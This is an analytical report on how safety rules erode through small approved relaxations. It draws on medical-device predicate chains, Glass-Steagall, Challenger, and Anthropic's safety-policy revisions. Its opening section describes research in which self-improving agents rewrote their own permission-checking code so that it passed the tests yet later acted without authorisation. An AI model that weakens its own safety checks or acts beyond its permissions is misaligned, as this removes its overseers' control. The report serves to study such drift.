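*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that rewrite the code that checks whether an action is authorised. The original program checked permission before every action. Some edited versions saved time by reusing an earlier answer, and they passed every test. The researchers then changed how permissions worked, so that an earlier answer could be out of date. The original program remained correct, but many edited ones acted without authorisation. If an agent's recent edits turn out to be unsafe in this way, its operator may want to restore an earlier version.

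In 22 of 48 runs, the system had a correct program in storage but kept using an unsafe one because it ranked programs by their old test scores. Retesting the stored programs under the new conditions fixed all 22 runs on the main tests, but a separate set of tests still found errors in a few runs. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a similar practice, in which developers rerun their original safety checks on every new release.

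Rejecting bad edits isn't enough if the current version is unsafe. In 14 cases, the gate correctly rejected both proposed replacements for a program that had already failed. In all 14, a rule that kept the current program left the unsafe one running, while a rule that restored the original made the agent safe. But the original is not always safe. After another change to the permission rules, every stored program failed, and the only safe option was to pause the agent until a new version passed.

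Editing still had benefits under these precautions. In the main experiment, agents that had to either pass the full current tests or return to a stored version that passed them ended with fully correct programs. They also cut running costs by more than 43% on average, excluding the cost of the tests.

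## What the records of regulated industries show

The agents in the editing loops could lose most of their safeguards in eight rounds. Regulated industries change more slowly, but some keep decades of records, which researchers can use to count the steps in a real series of decisions. Nobody can rerun those decisions with a different test, so the records are better evidence of how a rule changed than of what caused the harm that followed.

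### Medical devices that resemble earlier devices

To sell a medical device in the United States, a company usually has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. This is the 510(k) process. When Congress created the process in 1976, it let companies use devices already on sale as predicates, although nobody had been required to prove those devices safe. Each newly cleared device can then serve as the predicate for another. The process is a step test, because the FDA checks whether each new device is about as safe as its predicate, but may never check whether the first device in the chain was safe.

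Congress intended high-risk medical devices to go through premarket approval, which requires clinical data, but it temporarily let some use the less strict 510(k) process. At the end of 2012, the FDA had still not moved 19 types of these devices to premarket approval, including metal-on-metal hips. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such hip, the DePuy ASR XL, through 95 earlier devices and more than five decades. The FDA cleared it in 2008 without a clinical study. Two years later, the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide.

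Besides what looks like a long series of small losses, the ancestry contains two other faults. The first is in how the last step combined earlier devices. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), the ASR XL had three important features, each matching some earlier device, but no earlier device had all three. The features had passed one at a time, like the pairs of agent edits that were safe only separately.

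The other fault is at the start of the chain, in three hips from before 1976. Surgeons had long since stopped using them because patients so often needed a second operation. A baseline test would have compared the ASR XL with those three hips, and passing it would have meant very little, because a baseline is only useful if somebody has checked that it was acceptable.

Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the predicates of all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015 as far back as the public files allowed. A typical mesh cited one predicate, about four and a half years old. That predicate had a median of 33 ancestors behind it, spread over an average of seven generations. Almost all of the 400 ancestors descended from six meshes sold before 1976.

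An applicant has to list only the immediate predicates, so a reviewer who wants the full ancestry must reconstruct it. Zargar and Carr also looked for evidence behind the 11 meshes that had each led to more than 100 others, but found no clinical data for any of them in the FDA's public files. Three summaries mentioned laboratory tests but gave no usable detail. The FDA may hold unpublished evidence, but an outsider can't check whether any evidence supports the chain.

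Companies may even cite a predicate that its maker has recalled, unless the FDA or a court forced it off the market. Of the 74 recent meshes with a traceable ancestry, 12 descended from at least one of three meshes that their makers had recalled for serious design or material flaws. A newer mesh doesn't necessarily have the same flaw, since its manufacturer may have cited the old mesh for its shape and changed the material.

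*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) compared devices whose predicates had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind, with matched devices whose predicates did not. Devices in the first group were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). Matching may not remove every difference between the groups, because a kind of device that is hard to build well can produce recalls in every generation. But a reviewer could still use a predicate's recall history as a warning without knowing the cause.

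The age of the predicate may matter too. In a companion study that MedTech Dive reported, devices whose makers cited older predicates were less likely to be recalled. The faults of an older predicate have had more time to appear, and using one makes the comparison a little more like a baseline test. But companies may cite old predicates mainly for simple products that have hardly changed.

In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) found that devices with premarket approval, the stricter process, had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of 510(k) devices and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. The FDA sends the most dangerous devices through premarket approval, so the comparison doesn't show which process works better. Devices with premarket approval also accumulate changes. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found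 that each additional approved modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. The modifications may have caused some of the problems, or manufacturers may have modified devices that already had problems.

### When a chain changes the kind of device

Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, use "predicate creep" for a series of small differences that ends in a device quite unlike the first. Comparing every device with every ancestor takes a lot of work, so they proposed looking for changes in the product code, which the FDA assigns according to a device's purpose and technology. A new code in the ancestry marks a point where the device may have become a different kind of device.

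They tried this on the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, and found 50 devices with 15 product codes among them. These included codes for operating tables, surgical gauze and syringes that inflate balloons. No single step led from gauze to the robot. The manufacturer combined features of several familiar devices, and the FDA created a new code for the result. This is evidence of creep, but not of harm. Many surgeons value the robot, and a rule that allowed no creep would have forced every such invention into the slower process. A reviewer can use the product codes to see where to look, much as they could use the yes-or-no questions about the payment cap.

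*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, of which 96.2% went through the 510(k) process. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter et al., 2023) found that more than a third of the AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 had an immediate predicate without AI. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a study of products for intensive care, found that three of the 24 devices cleared through 510(k) cited predicates meant for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image.

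The steps also follow each other faster. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that the median predicate for the AI devices of 2024 had been on the market for 2.2 years. At that pace, seven generations would take about 15 years, compared with roughly 30 for the meshes, which leaves less time to discover each generation's faults before another one relies on it.

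Some chains of AI devices do start with a tested device. A company with a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device can ask for a "De Novo" review, in which the FDA assesses the device without a predicate. By Alshahrani's count, 22 of the 40 AI devices that passed this review opened categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 more AI devices.

### What the FDA compares a changed device with

The FDA recommends a stricter comparison when a manufacturer alters its own device. The manufacturer needs a new clearance only if the alteration "could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness, and it makes that judgement itself. In *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (1997), the FDA told manufacturers to compare the altered device with the version it last cleared, not the version on sale just before the change. They must apply for a new clearance once a single change, or "the sum of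 the incremental changes", crosses the threshold.

The invoice company could adopt the same rule. Managers could still raise the cap by up to 10%, but they would measure the 10% from the last cap that the board approved. As under a baseline test, the first increase would pass without a vote and the second, to $1,210, would go to the board. If the board approved it, $1,210 would become the new reference, and the fourth increase would be the next to need a vote. Over two years, the board would vote 12 times, each time on a rise of 21%, and could still end at $9,850 without ever considering the total. The FDA's rule catches changes that add up between clearances, but every clearance resets the count. (Regulators of nuclear plants and air quality keep totals that run for longer.)

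The 1997 memo was also unclear about combinations of changes, because it advised manufacturers to assess each type of change separately. The FDA tried to replace it in 2011, but industry objected that the new version would greatly increase the number of applications, and Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing it by law, according to the law firm Sidley (2017). The FDA replaced the memo with a 2017 edition of *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change*. Manufacturers should now assess multiple changes both separately and together, according to the law firm AGG's *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*. None of this guidance is legally binding, although the threshold itself is.

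The threshold also applies to improvements. A manufacturer that redesigns a part that has injured patients will probably need a new clearance, even if the redesign makes the device safer. This requirement guards against repairs with unexpected side effects, but it also delays good repairs and gives manufacturers a reason to describe an improvement as minor.

AI software can change too often for this procedure. In a *predetermined change control plan*, a manufacturer describes its planned updates and the tests each must pass. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application, and the manufacturer can then make those updates without applying again. The FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. Almarie and colleagues found that only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had one.

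A plan of this kind lets the reviewer consider the whole range of permitted changes at once, before any are made. A narrow range in effect limits the total change, but a vague one permits the manufacturer to make a series of changes that nobody will add up. When Congress wrote the plans into law in 2022, it closed one route to further creep by barring other devices from using a version updated under a plan as their predicate. They have to cite the version that the FDA reviewed.

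### The Federal Reserve's revenue limit

With the devices, nobody assessed the combined effect of the changes. American bank regulators, by contrast, gave public reasons each time they relaxed a limit, and Congress eventually voted on the whole change.

The Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from most of the business of issuing and trading securities, such as company shares and bonds. Section 20 of the Act barred many banks from having an affiliate "engaged principally" in that business, but the Act didn't define "principally". In 1987 the Federal Reserve, which supervises the companies that own banks, decided that an affiliate could do some of the restricted business if that business brought in no more than 5% of the affiliate's revenue. The rest could come from securities that banks were already free to handle, mainly government bonds. The Fed later raised the limit twice.

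| Limit took effect | Share of revenue | Restricted revenue allowed for every $100 of other revenue | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 5% | $5.26 | A business this small is not what the affiliate is "principally" engaged in |
| 1989 | 10% | $11.11 | The Fed had already treated 5–10% as lawful in 1987, and the affiliates had caused no serious trouble |
| 1997 | 25% | $33.33 | Experience of supervision and changes in the markets showed that 10% was unduly restrictive |

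The third column shows the practical effect. When the limit is a share *r* of all revenue, an affiliate with other revenue *E* can earn up to *rE*/(1 − *r*) from the restricted business. The fivefold rise in the percentage therefore raised the amount allowed more than sixfold.

A reviewer who followed only the percentage would also have missed several other changes. The Fed at first allowed only a few types of security, such as mortgage-backed bonds, but from 1989 it began to allow company bonds and shares. In 1996 it stopped counting some interest as restricted revenue. In 1997 it removed most of the "firewalls", the rules that kept each affiliate at a distance from its bank.

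Another change offset drift in the other direction. When interest rates fell in the early 1990s, the affiliates earned less on government bonds, so the same 10% limit allowed them a smaller amount of restricted business. In 1993 the Fed let them adjust for this. The adjustment roughly restored what the limit had permitted in 1989, though on paper it looks like a relaxation.

In November 1999 Congress repealed section 20. Some critics describe the sequence as a slow dismantling of the 1933 law by people who could not have repealed it openly. This view has some merit. The Fed's chairman, Paul Volcker, voted against the first step in 1987 because he feared that banks would lower their lending standards to win securities business, but he lost 3–2. In 1998 Citicorp merged with Travelers, which had a large insurance and securities business. Unless the law changed, the combined group would have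 had to sell much of its insurance business within a few years. That gave a very large company a reason to press for repeal, which is Volokh's mechanism of political power.

But some legislators would have approved the combined change in one step. In 1988, when the limit was still 5%, the Senate voted 94–2 to remove much of the barrier, though the House of Representatives did not do the same. In 1999 both houses passed the repeal by large majorities, voting directly on the difference between the new rule and the 1933 law, which is roughly what a baseline test requires.

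Economists had also begun to doubt the original reason for the barrier. Eugene White's *Before the Glass-Steagall Act* (1986) found that banks with securities businesses had been less likely than others to fail in the early 1930s. Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan's *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* (1994) found that securities issued by banks in the 1920s defaulted less often than similar ones from independent investment houses. If the original rule was based on a mistake about the 1920s, moving away from it corrected that mistake.

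The 2008 financial crisis did not settle the matter. Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns were investment banks without a large ordinary bank attached, and Washington Mutual failed through mortgage lending, so the old barrier would not have saved any of the three. But Citigroup, formed by the 1998 merger, needed a rescue. Defenders of the barrier add that repeal made banks larger and changed their attitude to risk, which is plausible but hard to measure. The three increases look more like a justified revision than an erosion, mainly because the Fed explained each one and legislators later decided on the change as a whole.

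### O-ring erosion before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, and the designers had not expected the gas to damage them at all. NASA had been finding such damage for more than four years and had approved further flights each time.

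| Date | What engineers found | What NASA accepted |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded an O-ring by 0.053 inches on the second flight | Flights could continue |
| December 1982 | The second O-ring might not seal if the first one failed | A waiver of the requirement for a reliable backup, approved in 1983 |
| February 1984 | Erosion occurred again, and tests suggested that a ring would still seal after losing 0.095 inches | Some erosion was an acceptable risk |
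| January 1985 | Soot had passed the first O-ring on the coldest launch so far | The condition was undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A first O-ring had lost 0.171 inches and failed to seal, and the second had eroded too | A formal constraint on launches, which managers then waived flight by flight |

The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) reconstructed these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* and called the process the normalization of deviance. She argued that managers mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to a common assumption that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. Engineers analysed each anomaly, explained it, and presented the case for flying at a formal review. Once a review had accepted some erosion, only worse erosion caused alarm. Because these relaxations were approved and documented, they are more like the company's 24 amendments than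 like an employee's failure to keep reading the requests.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, in effect applied a baseline test. In an appendix to its report, he pointed out that the designers had never meant the rings to erode. "Erosion was a clue that something was wrong", he wrote, and nobody could infer safety from it. NASA had argued that there was a safety margin because a ring could erode much further before it failed. Feynman replied that a part that behaves in a way nobody designed or understands has no known margin.

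Each successful shuttle flight made the argument for the next one seem stronger than it was. If the chance of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 25 on every flight, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 flights without a loss (0.96²⁴). Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe the same problem in a system that steers aircraft along a runway. Suppose operators let aircraft stray further from the centre line so that the aircraft can leave the runway sooner. Nothing goes wrong, so the operators relax another safeguard, and their clean record hides the rising risk. Denney and Pai propose recalculating the risk from how well each safeguard performs in operation, and comparing the result with the level that regulators originally approved. This makes it possible to notice a shrinking safety margin before an accident happens.

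Critics have objected that the term "normalization" understates the conflict involved. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, warned his managers in July 1985 that the joint could cause a catastrophe and loss of life. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in temperatures below 53°F, the lowest on any earlier flight. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it over the engineers' objections. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that Vaughan had mistaken an exercise of power for an effect of culture.

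Vaughan did describe the engineers' objections, which in her account failed partly because the same engineers had endorsed earlier flights, and partly because they could not support the 53°F limit with the kind of data that NASA's reviews required. The two explanations fit different moments. Until early 1985, most of the people involved seem to have accepted the erosion sincerely, and a record that showed them the original design requirement might have helped. On the last evening, the engineers knew what worried them but had no veto over the launch, and a better record would not have given them one.

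### Losing effect without an amendment

NASA and the Fed changed what they permitted, but policy drift happens without any such change. The political scientist Jacob Hacker (2004) made the idea prominent in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, a study of American social programmes. Researchers had looked for cuts to these programmes since the 1980s and found surprisingly few, because voters defended them. Hacker argued that they had overlooked a loss of protection that didn't require cuts. Family incomes had become less stable and employers less willing to provide health insurance, while the programmes stayed much the same, so the programmes covered a smaller part of the risks people faced.

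The federal minimum wage stayed at $5.15 an hour from September 1997 until July 2007. Consumer prices rose by about 29% in that time, so by the end $5.15 bought what $3.99 had bought in 1997. Workers lost nearly a quarter of the rule's protection without any amendment. Inflation has the opposite effect on a payment cap, which becomes stricter as prices rise.

Drift can be as deliberate as salami tactics. Hacker argued that opponents of a popular programme don't need the votes to repeal it if they have enough to block updates. Likewise, a manager who can't persuade the board to abolish the payment cap could oppose every proposal to add a daily limit while the agent's transfers rise from five a day to 5,000.

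This complicates any defence that works by making amendments difficult. Requiring a two-thirds majority, for example, would block some harmful relaxations, but it would also let a minority block the tightenings that a faster agent makes necessary. However, an unchanged rule whose effect declines has not always failed. Some people thought the minimum wage was too high in 1997 and welcomed its decline. As with an amendment, the question is whether anybody considered the new level and had good reasons for it.

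### Cases with famous endings

Challenger, the ASR XL hip and Glass–Steagall are well known because something went wrong or because people expected it to. If a researcher found that a series of small relaxations preceded nine out of ten disasters, this would not be evidence that such relaxations are dangerous if regulators had also relaxed nine in ten of the rules that never led to a disaster. NASA flew with many other anomalies that its reviews had accepted, and almost nobody writes books about the harmless ones. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after NASA had grown used to foam striking the spacecraft, shows that the pattern can recur. But researchers noticed the foam because of the accident, so the case doesn't show how often such acceptance is a mistake.

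Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the steps that led to it. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) recalls a common finding that accident inquiries tend to dwell on what an operator did wrong and neglect what made sense in the circumstances. In 1984, an engineer had a test result and a calculation that supported another flight, but a reader who knows about the 1986 accident sees a warning that the engineer ignored.

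Studies of large numbers of rules give a very different picture from the famous cases. In *Mozart and the Red Queen*, Ruhl and Salzman (2003) argue that American regulation mostly accumulates. They call this accretion, meaning a continuing increase in the number of separate requirements people must obey. Nobody has counted those requirements directly, so they used several rough measures. One was the length of the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the rules in force. It grew from just under 60,000 pages in 1970 to 134,723 in 1998.

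Attempts to reverse this growth achieved little. The Reagan administration had a reputation for deregulation but ended only four regulatory programmes in eight years. Florida's agencies repealed more than 5,000 rules after the governor challenged them to in 1995, but immediately began issuing hundreds of new ones. Ruhl and Salzman give several reasons. Companies find ways around a rule, so regulators write another to close the gap. Companies may also ask for more rules themselves, to clarify their duties or keep out competitors. The people who benefit from a rule usually defend it harder than the wider public attacks it. Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan had earlier compared regulation to a ratchet, because it tightens easily but loosens only slightly.

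Rules do not necessarily erode when nobody protects them, but the number of requirements does not measure how strict each one is. When the invoice company raises its cap from $1,000 to $9,850, it has exactly as many rules as before. Exempting existing suppliers and adding a paragraph to define them makes its rulebook longer but weakens the rule. The FDA's guidance on device changes grew more detailed between 1997 and 2017, yet throughout that period a new mesh could still rely on a mesh from before 1976.

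Accretion may even contribute to erosion. Ruhl and Salzman cite a 1990s survey in which nearly 70% of the corporate lawyers surveyed did not believe their companies could comply fully with environmental law. People who can't obey every rule must choose which to neglect, and a regulator that notices widespread neglect of a rule may relax it. A reviewer who wants to remove useless requirements therefore isn't necessarily working against safety.

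A better estimate of how often small relaxations do harm would start from a list of rules chosen without knowledge of their history. A researcher could take every numerical safety limit in force in one industry in 1990, record each later change and its stated reason, and compare accident rates under limits that changed in many steps, in one step or not at all. This comparison could still make relaxations look safer than they are, because regulators may relax a limit that has a good safety record. The mesh study comes closest to such a sample because Zargar and Carr included every mesh cleared in three years, whatever became of it. But they worked backwards from devices that reached the market, so they could not count the chains that ended because the FDA refused the next step.

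## The revision record of AI companies' safety policies and of the EU AI Act

AI companies have had safety policies only since 2023, but the record of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is almost complete. The company publishes every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules meant to keep its AI from causing a catastrophe. No famous disaster has followed any of these versions, so readers can still judge the amendments without hindsight.

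### Nine versions of one policy

When Anthropic wrote version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, its models did little more than chat, so the policy tied future safeguards to future capabilities. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model. It called each set of protections an AI Safety Level (ASL), describing ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and leaving the higher levels largely undefined. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the promise that mattered most to outsiders, which was that Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind.

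Eight amendments followed. The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund that the research organisation GovAI published.

| Version | Relaxed | Tightened or clarified | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; fewer fixed test methods; a wider exception for competitors' conduct | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; new reports on capabilities and safeguards | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones, and fixed methods went out of date |
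| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders | – | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats do not depend on theft |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No pledge to pause; security against states becomes advice to the industry | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, some outside review | One company's pause achieves little if competitors continue |
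| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | A narrower reading of the AI research threshold | Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it | Readers found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | – | An oversight trust can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None given |
| 3.3, May 2026 | – | New wording of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | The wording should match the threat more closely |
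| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer staff see unredacted risk reports; steady progress cannot meet the AI research threshold | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public report | Some information is very sensitive, and the threshold was hard to define |

In 2024, Anthropic extended its test interval from three months to six after missing a deadline. Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of policy updates that its latest tests had finished three days late. A fourfold increase in effective computing power still required new tests sooner. A three-day delay can't justify adding three months, but Anthropic also made a better argument, that the short interval had led its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. That is a good reason if the later tests were more thorough, which a reviewer could check.

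Anthropic admitted three other shortfalls at the same time. In one, it had not designed a set of tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer that version 1.0 required, and version 2.0 dropped the buffer because nobody could yet measure it with confidence. In both cases practice departed from the rule, and an amendment then changed the rule to match the practice. But Anthropic disclosed the departures itself and judged that they had posed minimal risk.

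In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard by changing a footnote. The standard protects a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, from theft. It had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, which Anthropic called a "minor revision". Later that month, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time and had to meet the narrowed standard.

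The timing is a reason to examine Anthropic's explanation closely, but it does not make the explanation wrong. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gives a personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that some staff had believed ASL-3 security must stop even technical employees with authorised access to the weights, while others had always understood it to require less. The new footnote was therefore a large relaxation for the first group and hardly a change for the second.

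The amendment of 29 April 2026 strengthened oversight by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. The Trust gained the power to request an external review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers, and it now receives regular briefings. It still has no veto over the policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

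### Which version each comparison uses

Anthropic promises to log every amendment, but only as "the differences from the prior draft", so the changelog is a series of step tests. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), last updated on 2 December, also offers redlines, which are copies of the policy with the changes marked. There are redlines for versions 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.4 but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, although 2.0 and 3.0 made the largest changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on how the policy has changed since the previous risk report. None of these compares the current policy with version 1.0, so a reader who wants a baseline test has to do it by hand, using the old versions that are online.

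Someone who relied on the logs would also miss some relaxations. Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out that version 2.0 widened this exception to any competitor about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did not list this change among the "most notable changes" in its changelog. Version 2.1 dropped the duty to define the next level's tests in advance. Anthropic recorded this in the policy's changelog, but on its website it called the update minor and listed only the additions.

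Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a justification whenever they materially change their safety framework. Anthropic complies with the law through a separate document, so the requirement does not seem to apply to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The law requires a justification for each material change but not for the changes' combined effect.

Anthropic keeps a better record of its newer safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and target date of every goal that the company has completed or substantially changed, so readers can compare the result with the original promise. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set itself the goal that by January 2027 it would find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. It reported success in October 2026. Anthropic also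 undertakes to try not to make goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them", a rule that concerns the reason for an amendment, whatever its size.

### Five wordings of one threshold

Small changes accumulated most clearly in the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic worries about this capability because it could make every other danger arrive sooner.

| Version | What meets the threshold |
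|---|---|
| 2.0 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | Lower level: AI that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Upper level: AI that dramatically accelerates progress |
| 3.0 | Only the upper level, defined as two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| 3.1 | The same, but counting progress in AI capabilities and not the productivity of researchers |
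| 3.4 | The same, but overall progress must speed up. Steady progress does not count, even if it would be far slower without AI |

The distinction in version 3.1 matters because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might not achieve that, because their experiments also need computing power.

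Anthropic made the change in version 3.4 to detect when AI progress becomes self-reinforcing. If AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes, the trend may continue at the same speed. The argument is sensible, but the change means AI could come to account for much of the company's progress without meeting the threshold.

Every change since version 2.1 has made the threshold harder to meet, and Anthropic had a plausible reason each time. A baseline test would compare later versions with version 2.1, which required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own once AI could do an entry-level researcher's job. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and, with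 it, the duty to provide that explanation. Anthropic still did some of the analysis. It had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its new risk reports cover some of the same ground.

### The argument over version 3.0

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reviewed what it had hoped to achieve in 2023. This is the closest it has come to a baseline test, although it compared results with aims and did not list the duties it was dropping. It counted as successes that the policy had pushed its staff to build better classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers) and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months.

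Anthropic had also expected its thresholds to give governments a clear signal, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available before it ended. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the safeguards for future models looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research institute RAND judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

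Karnofsky adds that the old policy gave Anthropic the wrong incentives. Its leaders thought that models might well reach the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to secure the model weights against states by then without a pause that could last years. Because declaring a threshold crossed could have meant such a pause, staff were under pressure to conclude that models had not crossed it. He also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would persuade anyone else to stop while the evidence of danger remained ambiguous. He thinks it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but not hard to change policies in general.

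Critics mostly attack the broken promise rather than the decision to change course. In the comment thread on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In his view, a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who had earlier rebuked someone for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger replied that he had only said what the conditions were, not that Anthropic would never change them.

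Karnofsky answers that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. But he accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding pledge and that Anthropic is responsible for it. This concession supports the critics' main complaint. It does not settle whether the company should have kept the pledge, and Habryka himself thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. (Some commenters also noted that Karnofsky and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stood to gain financially from the company's growth, which is a reason to check their arguments but not an answer to them.)

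Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They thought Anthropic could either pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the exception for competitors, or drop the pledge openly. They preferred the third option because the second would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also noted that version 3.0 relaxed future protections but left existing ones in place. Their main worries were that Anthropic still grades much of its own work and that other companies would copy the relaxation without the new reports.

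Anthropic made its largest relaxation, version 3.0, in one step and gave its reasons publicly, so this was not a case of salami tactics. But an earlier amendment made that step look smaller. By 2026 the company's defenders could say that the pledge had always been conditional on what competitors did. That claim fairly described version 2.2, which had a wide exception, but was much less accurate for version 1.0, which allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. Someone who compared version 3.0 only with its predecessor would therefore underestimate how far the policy had moved.

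### A pause that the policy did not require

In November 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the wording from one filing to the next. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it. On 10 November the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The last two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

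METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic might already have crossed the line by 15 July, although the risk of catastrophe at that time was low. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic had let its researchers see internal data. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration on one measure at less than twofold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. On another measure, METR estimated 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic承认限制直接加速AI开发的能力*. These measurements were too imprecise to show whether the true figure was above or below 2, so the decision depended on judgement. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet" for July, applying a definition that was then one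 week old.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the pause would last about six weeks and could continue if the company was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one model while it improved its monitoring. Amodei wrote that the classifiers that block misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. He did not give the research threshold as the reason for the pause.

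Reaching the threshold would not have required a pause anyway. Under version 3.4, it commits Anthropic to keep central records of its AI development, search them for security threats, run ambitious security projects, test its models' behaviour and publish risk reports with outside review. Anthropic must delay its work only in certain cases that depend on competitors. One such case is when Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the threshold, and there is clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one.

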